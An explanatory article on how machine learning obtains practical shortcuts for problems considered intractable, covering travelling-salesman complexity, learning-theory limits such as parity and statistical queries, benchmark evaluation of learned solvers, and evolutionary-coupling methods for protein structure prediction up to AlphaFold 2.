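# How Often Machine Learning Finds Shortcuts Through Problems Thought Intractable

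## What makes a problem look intractable, and what counts as a shortcut

In computer science, a problem is intractable when every known method for solving it becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Scientists use the word more loosely, for anything that looks hopeless to compute: the shape into which a protein chain will fold, the best move in a chess position, the weather next week. Machine learning, the fitting of mathematical models to examples, now gives useful answers to many cases of all three. A success of this kind is a shortcut, meaning a method that gets good enough answers, on the instances that matter, at far less cost than exhaustive search or full simulation. (An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one protein or one chess position. Machine-learning researchers also use "shortcut" for a misleading cue that a model picks up from its training data, which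 is a different thing.)

Such successes rarely refute the mathematics, though they can appear to. A hardness theorem is usually about solving every possible instance exactly, and the people who use these models seldom need exact answers or a method that works on every instance.

### Counting, proof and chaos

The crudest reason to think a problem intractable is that it has too many possible solutions to check one by one. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once. With the starting city fixed, the other cities can follow in (n−1)! orders, but this counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so there are (n−1)!/2 possible tours. For 20 cities, that is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years for 20 cities and about 800 years for 22. A Washington Post statement that a laptop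 would take 1,000 years to solve the problem for 22 cities is presumably based on this arithmetic.

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* rebuts that statement. Between December 2024 and March 2025, William Cook and three colleagues computed the tour and proved that no other order of stops saves even a second of estimated walking time. They did this without listing all the possible tours, which number roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. One program, LKH, found an extremely good tour. Another, Concorde, established how short any real tour could be by solving an easier problem, in which the salesman may travel fractions of roads, and then adding restrictions step by step.

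A huge number of possible answers doesn't by itself make a problem intractable. Putting 20 names in alphabetical order also means picking one arrangement out of 20!, and an ordinary sorting routine does it in fewer than a hundred comparisons. Finding the shortest route through n cities, whatever the distances between them, takes on the order of n²2ⁿ steps with a 1962 method that stores and reuses the best partial routes. For 20 cities that is about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do quickly, but the number grows so fast that for 100 cities it is about 10^34.

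A proof of hardness is a much better reason for pessimism. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if it can't find one that fast. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for all of NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so NP-hardness is strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast general method exists. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time on some inputs, and some problems, such as deciding whether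 an arbitrary program ever stops, have no general algorithm at all.

Chaos is a separate obstacle that has more to do with information than with computing time. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially. An initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a constant of the system. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement therefore extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount, and a faster computer does not help with that. The limit applies to the exact state, however, and averages or large-scale patterns may stay predictable for longer.

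### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes worst-case complexity, which is how running time on the hardest instances grows with problem size. This can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is in practice. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the famous example of the simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints). In 1972 Klee and Minty built contrived linear programs that force it to take exponential time, but in practice it routinely solves programs with millions of variables. Worst-case analysis ranks it below the ellipsoid method, the first algorithm for linear programming with a polynomial worst-case guarantee, even though the ellipsoid method is not competitive with it in practice.

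Average-case complexity measures how hard a problem is over a distribution of instances, which specifies how often each one arises, rather than on the hardest instance. Expected running time is an unreliable test of whether an algorithm is "fast on average". Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. If all inputs are equally likely, its expected running time is polynomial. On a machine that squares every running time, the expected time becomes exponential, though this change should not affect whether the algorithm counts as fast. They prefer a definition due to Leonid Levin, which requires that the probability of running longer than T be at most a polynomial in n divided by T^c, for some constant c > 0. This definition allows very slow inputs if they are correspondingly rare.

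Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, since a cipher that resists attack for only a few keys leaves most of its users unprotected. Whether average-case hardness follows from P ≠ NP was a major open question when Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote, and they review results showing that certain proof techniques cannot settle it. A proof that a problem is NP-hard therefore does not establish whether its typical instances are hard, which depends on which instances are typical.

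### Four ways a true hardness result fails to bind

**The instances are special.** Suppose the 20 cities lie on a circle. A shortest tour never crosses itself. If the salesman goes from A to B and later from C to D, and these legs cross, he can shorten the tour by going from A to C, travelling the stretch between C and B in reverse, and then going from B to D. A shortest tour therefore visits the outermost cities, those that a rubber band stretched around the map would touch, in their order along the band, as Hougardy and Zhong (2018) recall in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*. On a circle the band touches every city, so the best tour follows the circle. A computer can find this order for n cities in time proportional to n log n, according to *Parameterized Runtime Analyses of Evolutionary Algorithms for the Euclidean Traveling Salesperson Problem* (2012).

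The general problem is as hard as before, but this family of instances has compressible structure, a regularity that lets a short description replace a huge table of answers. One rule replaces a search through 6 × 10^16 candidates, and it works equally well for a million cities. A model trained only on circular maps might learn the rule and score perfectly on them, but that score wouldn't show how well it handles other maps.

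Moving a few cities inside the band can make an instance much harder to solve. Hougardy and Zhong placed cities along the sides of an equilateral triangle and along the lines from its corners to its centre. Their 199-city instance has 165 cities on the sides, where the rubber-band rule still fixes the order, and 34 inside. Concorde needs several days to solve an instance of about this size, more than a million times as long as it needs for a standard benchmark instance with a similar number of cities. According to their fitted curve, the running time doubles with roughly every ten cities added. By contrast, the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* records an optimal tour of 383 mountain peaks that took 0.88 seconds to compute, though on a different machine.

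Hougardy and Zhong used geometry to find the unique best tour (up to symmetry) for a slightly thinned-out version of their instances. Anyone who knows how these instances were made can solve them easily, even though they are very hard for Concorde. One solver's failure is therefore weak evidence that an instance has no exploitable regularity.

Computer scientists have long looked for such "islands of tractability" inside NP-hard problems. Roughgarden discusses clustering, or sorting data points into coherent groups, which is NP-hard in almost every natural formulation even though simple programs do it with little trouble. A possible explanation is that "clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter", because the difficult instances are shapeless clouds of points that nobody wants to cluster. Theorems support part of this explanation by showing that the best grouping can be easy to find if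 it survives small changes to the distances between points. Logic problems show a similar split between industrial and random instances.

**An approximate answer is enough.** How far this helps depends on the problem's details. In the travelling salesman problem, if the distances between cities are arbitrary numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. If a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, an algorithm from the 1970s guarantees a tour at most 3/2 times the shortest. Half a century of work has lowered that factor by only about 10^-34, according to *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026). Guaranteeing a factor of 123/122, or within about 0.8 per cent of the shortest, is NP-hard. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, polynomial-time algorithms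 can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour.

These are still guarantees for the worst instance, and typical results are far better. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested LKH-3, a version of the LKH program, on maps of 1,002 to 18,512 cities. On average, the program's tours came within 0.03 per cent of the best known.

**Amortisation** means doing a large amount of computation once, during training, so that each later answer takes little. If training takes T units of computation, each answer from the trained model takes a, and each answer from the older method takes s, the model saves computation overall after T/(s − a) answers. Theorists have studied related ideas. Roughgarden describes self-improving algorithms, which tune themselves to a stream of inputs from an unknown distribution. A sorting program of this type can learn to use fewer than the usual n log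 n comparisons if the distribution permits. Digulescu, in *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice*, considers algorithms that come with a "hint", a block of data computed in advance that depends only on the size of the input. A trained network's parameters resemble such a hint. But as Digulescu notes, finding the hint may take exponential time or be no easier than the original problem. Amortisation also requires many similar instances, and it doesn't help with a single unusual one.

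**The data already contain traces of the answer.** Finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. But in a network of 10,000 people, where any two are acquainted with probability one half, introducing 1,000 of them to one another gives each about 500 new acquaintances. Chance alone makes the total vary by only about 50 from person to person, so listing the best-connected people reveals the group. If only 30 people are introduced, each gains about 15 acquaintances, too few to stand out from the chance variation. Roughgarden describes research on how large the hidden group must be in such "planted" problems before a fast algorithm can recover it. The evolutionary record of proteins contains similar traces. A model that relies on traces has not learned to do the search, and its accuracy should fall where they are sparse.

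### Three claims and one test

Announcements of success often don't distinguish between claims that a model solves the general problem, solves typical instances, or beats the best earlier method. The circle rule, for example, works perfectly on its own family of instances, but it is useless as a general method and doesn't improve on what geometers already knew.

Feng and colleagues independently checked the claims by running 16 learned solvers on eight optimisation problems, including routing, scheduling and facility placement, with an hour allowed for each instance. They took their instances from competitions and public collections, whereas most earlier tests had used small synthetic ones. They measured each solver's gap to the best known solution, counting a missing or invalid answer as a gap of 100 per cent.

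LEHD, a neural network for the travelling-salesman problem, had a published gap of 0.72 per cent on a standard benchmark. Its gap was 10 per cent on the new "easy" set and 77 per cent on the "hard" set. Part of the 77 per cent reflects missing answers, since LEHD returned nothing within the hour for the largest map, which has ten million cities. The easy set has no map of that size, yet the gap there was still more than ten times the published one. The new maps were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data in size and layout. In another experiment, the team trained the same type of network on two versions of a problem about connecting points by the tree of lowest total weight. It soon learned which junctions to use when the points lay in a plane, but made no progress on graphs without that geometry, which suggests that it had depended on nearness in space.

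The choice of baseline, the simpler or older method that a new model must beat, matters just as much. On the easy travelling-salesman maps, a simple classical procedure called 2-OPT left a gap of 20.09 per cent, and DIFUSCO, which adds a neural network to 2-OPT, cut the gap to 4.19 per cent. A paper that compared only those two could report a large success, but LKH-3, which involves no learning, left a gap of 0.03 per cent.

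FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes and revises algorithms, did, however, beat the best classical solver in the comparison on the hard instances of a delivery-routing problem. Its average gap over all eight problems was 20.35 per cent, so the win is weak evidence of its general reliability. The results date from 2025 and are even weaker evidence about newer language models.

In later sections, a method counts as a shortcut only if it beats a strong baseline on new instances. A strong baseline is the best method available at the time, run with comparable computing resources. A method can beat it by finding better answers with the same computation or equally good answers with much less. New instances are absent from the training data and representative of the cases people care about. FunSearch passes this test on delivery routing. DIFUSCO fails it, although its network plainly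 learned something. The test is harsh on useful engineering like DIFUSCO, and a model that passes one year may fail the next if the baseline improves.

The test also does not distinguish between shortcuts found by people and those found by machine learning. The travelling salesman solvers LKH and Concorde are shortcuts too, and people built them by hand over decades. When a learned solver loses to them, that does not show that the problem lacks exploitable structure, because programmers had already found much of that structure.

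## Which functions neural networks can and cannot learn efficiently

Programmers spent decades finding the structure that LKH and Concorde exploit, but a neural network has to find structure from examples. Learning theory is the study of when it can do so with a reasonable number of examples and amount of computation. In this theory, a problem is an unknown function from inputs to answers, such as from a chess position to its best move. The learner is given some inputs with their answers and has to predict the answers for new inputs.

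### No free lunch

A famous theorem appears to rule this out. In the version David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems. For any set of training examples and any new input, exactly half of the functions that agree with the examples output yes on the new input and half output no, so any prediction is right for half of them.

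The no free lunch theorem weights all functions equally, and almost all functions are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quantify this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. At most about one string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. By contrast, the team used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried, by far more than would be plausible by chance. They also reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, which have no spatial layout, into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones.

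Networks can exploit such regularity because they favour simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this preference in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. The team trained networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.

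The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, but a network with random weights computes any particular one of them with probability of roughly 2^(−K). Each level of complexity therefore gets a similar share of the total probability, whereas a function picked at random from all functions is nearly always complicated. Starting with larger random weights weakened the network's preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the greater number of complicated functions, and accuracy on simple targets fell clearly. Networks with either size of starting weights did badly on very complicated targets.

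Researchers dispute how much this explains. In classical theory, a learner provably generalises well if it chooses from a sufficiently limited class of models. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no such theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to its accuracy on new cases, so explaining accuracy by simplicity relies on an unstated assumption about the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any predictor favours functions that are short in some description language. The seven-bit experiment answers part of the objection, because accuracy changed when the team altered the preference for simplicity and kept the task fixed. It can't show that protein folding or chess is simple in the sense that suits a network, which is a separate fact about each problem.

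### Functions built from small pieces

Many natural problems plausibly share a more specific kind of structure, called compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it consists of pieces that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of pieces grows no faster than some power of d (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

An arbitrary yes-or-no function of 20 bits needs a table of about a million entries. A function that works like a knockout tournament, combining bits in pairs and then combining the results until one bit remains, needs only 76. It is made of 19 two-input functions, each described by a four-entry table.

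The saving also applies to the number of examples needed. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard bound for learning one of H possible rules. With probability 1 − δ, a rule that fits m random examples has an error rate of at most (ln H + ln(1/δ))/m. If the learner knows the tournament's layout, H is at most 2^76, and about 570 examples guarantee 90 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence. For arbitrary functions of 20 bits, the same formula gives seven million examples, which is more than the number of possible inputs.

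Deep networks suit compositionally sparse functions because their layers can match the way these functions are built from simpler ones. To approximate such a function of d continuous variables to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network with matching connections needs about dε^(−2). For 20 variables and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 10^20 parameters for the shallow network and 2,000 for the deep one, ignoring constants.

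Compositional sparsity, however, is far too broad to serve as a test of what networks can learn. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has it, including the encryption step of a cipher. They also cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues that no polynomial-time learner can learn every small circuit from inputs and outputs alone if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The bound in the tournament example limits how many examples a learner needs, but not how long it may take to find a rule that fits them.

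### Ten relevant bits among a hundred

The parity problem isolates this difficulty. Each input is a string of 100 random bits. Its label is 1 if the number of ones in ten particular positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The learner sees labelled strings and has to find the ten positions among about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets. The rule itself is short, since 44 bits are enough to specify the right set and nine two-input XOR gates can compute the label. Parity also arises outside textbook exercises, for example in the winning strategy for the game of Nim.

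Sixty examples are almost always enough to determine the answer. A wrong set matches each label with probability one half, so after 60 examples the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is 1.7 × 10^13 divided by 2^60, or about 0.000015. A learner with unlimited time could find the right set by testing every one.

Parity prevents a learner from saving time by improving a rough guess step by step. Suppose the learner has nine positions right and one wrong. Its answer is incorrect exactly when the bit it missed differs from the bit it wrongly included. Those bits are independent and random, so the answer is right half the time, just as it would be with no correct positions. More generally, parities over different sets of bits have zero correlation with each other (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*).

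Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the average error. This works well when a slightly better guess has a slightly lower error, which isn't the case for parity. Networks' bias toward simple functions doesn't help either, because parity is easy to program but not simple for a network. Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a standard network with random weights correlating appreciably with a parity of a few bits is exponentially small in the number of input bits.

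Linear algebra, by contrast, solves the problem almost immediately. Let aᵢ be 1 if position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Each labelled string then gives an equation, a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = label, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose the string 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. The first equation is a₁ + a₂ = 1, and subtracting it from the third gives a₃ = 1. The second then gives a₂ = 0, so a₁ = 1, and the relevant positions are the first and the third. For 100 bits, a learner needs at least 100 equations in general, and 110 random ones fail to determine a unique solution less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes on the order of 100³, or a million, steps.

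This method is unreliable when labels can be wrong. If each label is wrong with probability 10 per cent, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about one in 38,000. A computer could keep drawing fresh sets of equations until one worked, but for 1,000 bits it would need more than 10^45 attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a faster algorithm for noisy parity, but its running time is subexponential, which is still far from polynomial. Barak and colleagues report that noisy parity of k among n bits is widely believed to require time that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption.

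Dead ends in training don't explain the difficulty either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a network of two-input pieces arranged in a tree. The network can represent the parity of all n bits exactly. The paper proves that a broad class of false minima, points where every small change increases the error although better solutions exist elsewhere, cannot occur. But from some half-learned states, every downhill path is so flat that training may take an extremely long time to find one.

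### Learning from averages

Statistical-query theory, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, explains why gradient descent struggles to learn some functions. In this model, the learner can request the average of any bounded quantity over the data, to within an error of τ, but cannot see individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this model because each step uses an average over a batch of examples.

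Such averages reveal little about parity because the squared correlations between any one query and all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² candidate sets can therefore produce an answer that differs from zero by more than τ, and an answer of zero eliminates only those. With τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 1.7 × 10^13 sets, so a learner may need more than a billion queries. Each training step makes one query per weight, so a larger network can take fewer steps, but without reducing the total work.

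Known training methods come close to this limit. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k bits among n, with k from two to four and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. All of them could learn the task, and the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded early, so the drop was not due to luck. The weights on the relevant bits were growing slowly while the error stayed near chance. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of gradient descent succeeds with batches of about n^(k−1) examples. For ten bits among 100, that is 10^18 examples per batch, ignoring constants and logarithms.

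These lower bounds do not rule out efficient learning in every case. Singhal and colleagues prove that gradient descent with b-bit precision needs on the order of √N/2^b examples, where N is the number of candidate sets. For N = 1.7 × 10^13 and ordinary 32-bit numbers, this is less than one example, so the theorem is informative only for much larger problems. The bounds also assume that the learner sees only averages. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that a network can in principle learn parity in polynomial time when training lets it combine individual examples freely, but the network must be specially built to imitate another algorithm.

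The same work shows that an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns parity efficiently when it is also trained on the intermediate results. Each intermediate result depends on only two earlier bits, so the network learns many easy functions instead of one hard one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound for the parity of all input bits in this setting, and a much worse one without the intermediate steps.

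Singhal and colleagues searched for rules without gradient descent. They gave labelled examples to a pretrained language model, prompted it to propose short programs, and kept the program with the fewest errors on held-out examples. With 200 examples, this method often recovered the exact rule, including for variants of parity. Transformers trained on the same examples fitted them but failed on longer inputs. Parity presumably appeared many times in the language model's training text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about rules that nobody has written down.

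### Functions that give partial credit

Two functions of the same bits can differ enormously in how long they take to learn. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ with the "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, where the network must find the four bits among d inputs. Training finds z₁ quickly in the staircase because z₁ correlates with the output by itself. The network can then use the term z₁z₂ to find z₂, and so on. Training on the single product takes much longer because no bit correlates with the output by itself.

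Their measure, leap complexity, is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when a function's terms are added one at a time, in the order that keeps this number smallest. The staircase has leap 1 and the product has leap 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. With 100 input bits, that means about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product. A ten-bit parity has leap 10 and would take about 10^18. Adding a few lower-degree terms to a function can make it far easier to learn, even though it takes longer to write down.

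When a network was trained on a function of 100 bits whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, its error fell in stages, with a plateau before it learned each new group of variables. The proof covers only certain functions of Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. The conjecture also assumes that the inputs are independent, but the pixels of a photograph and the residues of a protein are not.

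### Exchanging examples for computing time

Sixty examples are enough to solve the ten-bit parity by exhaustive search. With 110, elimination solves it in a tiny fraction of the time, so extra data can replace computation. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that for some learning problems, any fast learner needs more examples than a slow one would, provided that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions, taken from cryptography or average-case complexity.

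The construction uses satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of assigning true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Each function to be learned belongs to one formula. A useful example contains the formula and one bit of its encoded solution. The encoding is redundant, so anyone who has most of the bits can reconstruct the rest.

One useful example therefore determines the whole function, but to use it the learner has to solve the formula, which may take exponential time. If the number of examples is proportional to n, the number of variables, the learner can read the solution off the labels. The team's theorem gives problems of this kind that a learner can solve in linear time from about n examples, but not in polynomial time from about log n examples. Under a stronger assumption, that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, reducing the examples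 from one multiple of n to a smaller one raises the time from linear to exponential.

These functions would not come up in practice, but the mechanism is familiar from problems whose data contain traces of the answer. The examples include the result of a computation too large for the learner to do itself.

### Measuring how much structure a learner can extract

These results all concern particular families of functions. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that applies to any data set. It builds on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the model and then the data with the model's help. A more elaborate model is better only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression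 Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks roughly follow this rule on a partly synthetic benchmark. The networks relied on simple misleading cues when they had little data and moved to more complex features as the data grew.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. From all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within time T, they choose the one that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the expected length of the data when encoded with P's probabilities. For the chosen program, the first term is the data's epiplexity and the second is the data's time-bounded entropy. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy, while a million alternating zeros and ones have almost none of either.

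The time limit matters most for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could describe the string by the generator and its key. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, which means the observer can learn almost nothing from it even if a short program produced it.

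Nobody can search all programs, so the team estimated epiplexity by training networks. The easier of their two methods adds up how much the error at each training step exceeds the final error. Its estimates are often several times larger than those of the more rigorous method, but the two methods rank data sets similarly.

The first experiments used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each update from their own state and their two neighbours' states. The network had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which is periodic, entropy and epiplexity were both low, and the network soon predicted perfectly. Rule 30 gave maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity, as expected of a computationally irreducible process, which nobody can predict faster than by running it. Rule 54 gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity, and the network kept improving as it trained.

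Another experiment with rule 54 shows that a shortcut can be longer than the exact rule. Networks with little computing power had to learn the moving patterns that the rule produces and how these collide. The estimated epiplexity rose with computing power up to a threshold, then fell abruptly. Above the threshold, a network that worked through the intermediate states did better, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

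With equal computing budgets, web text had the highest epiplexity of three natural data sets, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity than records in the usual order. Networks trained first on these reordered records were also more accurate at judging which side stood better, after further training on that task.

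A problem with low epiplexity can be either trivial, like rule 15, or hopeless, like rule 30, so the measure is hard to interpret without the entropy. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness either. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) constructs two representations of the same data that score identically on an approximation to epiplexity, although one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing.

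### Placing a natural problem in advance

These measures are hard to apply to a new scientific problem because they need information that usually comes only with a solution. Calculating the leap requires knowing the target function's terms. Estimating epiplexity requires training a network on the data, which already largely shows whether a network can learn the problem. Statistical-query bounds require a precisely defined family of candidate functions, and nobody has one for protein structures or weather.

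Some proofs concern functions that arise naturally, such as the Möbius function from number theory. It is 0 for whole numbers divisible by the square of a prime. For all others, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves limits on how well networks can learn it by noisy gradient descent, but notes that a different learning algorithm might avoid these limits.

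Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, tries to classify tasks in advance by the quality of their feedback. The five levels range from tasks where no observation can separate rival hypotheses to tasks where a machine can check every output immediately. Zhao expects predictable progress at the top level and uses this to explain why models learned to program so well. Parity is a counterexample if fast checking is enough for such progress, because a computer can test a proposed set of ten positions against 60 examples almost instantly. Zhao also emphasises that errors in code are local, so a compiler can point to the faulty line. A failed parity check does not indicate which position to change.

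## Protein structure prediction: reading the record left by evolution

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 standard kinds. Most of these chains fold into a characteristic three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence of residues cheaply, but finding its shape can take months or years. Biologists have therefore tried for more than half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

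### A search that the chain never makes

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain can't fold by trying every possible shape. In the usual version of his argument, each residue can take three positions relative to its neighbours, so a chain of 100 residues has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Even at ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take more than 10^27 years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

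As with the travelling salesman's tours, the number of possible arrangements alone is little evidence of how hard the problem is. If every residue could settle into its correct position independently of the others, 300 trials would be enough. Residues do affect one another, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig and two colleagues calculated that a modest energy penalty for wrong local positions would reduce the folding time to a realistic length.

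The hardness proofs for protein folding concern simplified chains, such as strings of beads on a grid. Some beads repel water and the others don't. A fold scores one point for each pair of water-repelling beads that sit side by side on the grid but aren't neighbours along the chain, and the best fold has the highest score. A chain of four beads whose two ends repel water scores 0 when it is straight and 1 when it bends into a U. In 1998 two groups of computer scientists proved that finding the best fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, one group for a flat grid and the other for a three-dimensional grid.

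Natural proteins, however, differ from arbitrary chains because natural selection has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reproducibly. A chain that folds unreliably is usually useless to the organism that makes it, and it may clump together with others and do damage. A folding chain has no special means of solving hard optimisation problems, so if its lowest-energy shape were very hard to find, it would get stuck in another one. The shapes that proteins take in cells must therefore be ones that a chain can reach easily, whether or not they have the lowest energy.

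As couteiral recalls in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), programs that searched for the lowest-energy shape still rarely succeeded, because their energy formulas were crude and the search kept ending in false minima. The dependable method was to use a similar protein's known structure as a scaffold, but the two proteins had to share at least 25 to 30 per cent of their residues.

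### How mutations reveal contacts

The sequences contain more information about shape than this method used. Different species carry versions of the same protein that usually have the same shape, even though many of their residues differ. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may make the protein work poorly until the other changes to compensate.

Suppose three positions in a protein hold the following residues in eight species. K (lysine) is positively charged, E (glutamate) is negatively charged, and S (serine) and T (threonine) are uncharged.

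| Position | Sp. 1 | Sp. 2 | Sp. 3 | Sp. 4 | Sp. 5 | Sp. 6 | Sp. 7 | Sp. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | K | K | K | K | E | E | E | E |
| 30 | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T |
| 47 | E | E | E | E | K | K | K | K |

Positions 12 and 47 always carry opposite charges, which attract each other. If they were unrelated, K at 12 and E at 47 would occur together in about two of the eight species, since each occurs in half of them. They occur together in four. Mutual information measures this excess. It is the sum of p(a,b) log₂[p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b))] over all pairs of residues, where p(a,b) is the fraction of species with residue a at one position and b at the other. For positions 12 and 47 it is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, so either residue fully predicts the other. Positions 12 and 30 share 0 bits. A reasonable guess is that positions 12 and 47 touch, even though 34 residues lie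 between them along the chain.

Eight species would be far too few in practice. If all 100 positions of a protein varied at random, with two residues occurring four times each, about 140 of the 4,950 pairs of positions would predict each other perfectly by chance. With 40 species and two residues occurring 20 times each, the expected number drops below one in ten million. Shared ancestry is also a problem, because if the first four species in the table inherited K and E from a common ancestor, a single pair of mutations could explain the whole pattern. A useful alignment (a table of related sequences with corresponding positions in the same column) therefore needs many sequences, including some from distant relatives.

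Positions can also correlate without touching. Suppose A touches B and B touches C, and each position holds one of two residues equally often. If A's residue suits B's in 90 per cent of species and B's suits C's in 90 per cent, A and C will also appear matched in 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), however far apart they are. Direct-coupling analysis and similar methods fit one statistical model to all positions at once, so that the links A–B and B–C can account for the correlation between A and C. couteiral traces the idea of using correlated mutations to 1994 and describes the early methods as slow and dependent on very large alignments. Even a handful of correct contacts between distant parts of a chain helped a great deal, because they left only a few plausible shapes.

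### From an alignment to coordinates

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from known structures how to interpret alignments instead of relying on a hand-built statistical model. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) describes the system. Given a new sequence, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related sequences and aligns them. It can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.

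The network then works on two tables. One, the alignment, has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other holds a list of numbers for every pair of residues, describing how the two might be related in space. A component called the Evoformer passes information back and forth between the tables in 48 rounds. If columns 12 and 47 of the alignment vary together, the entry for that pair changes, and the revised pair table affects how the network weighs the alignment.

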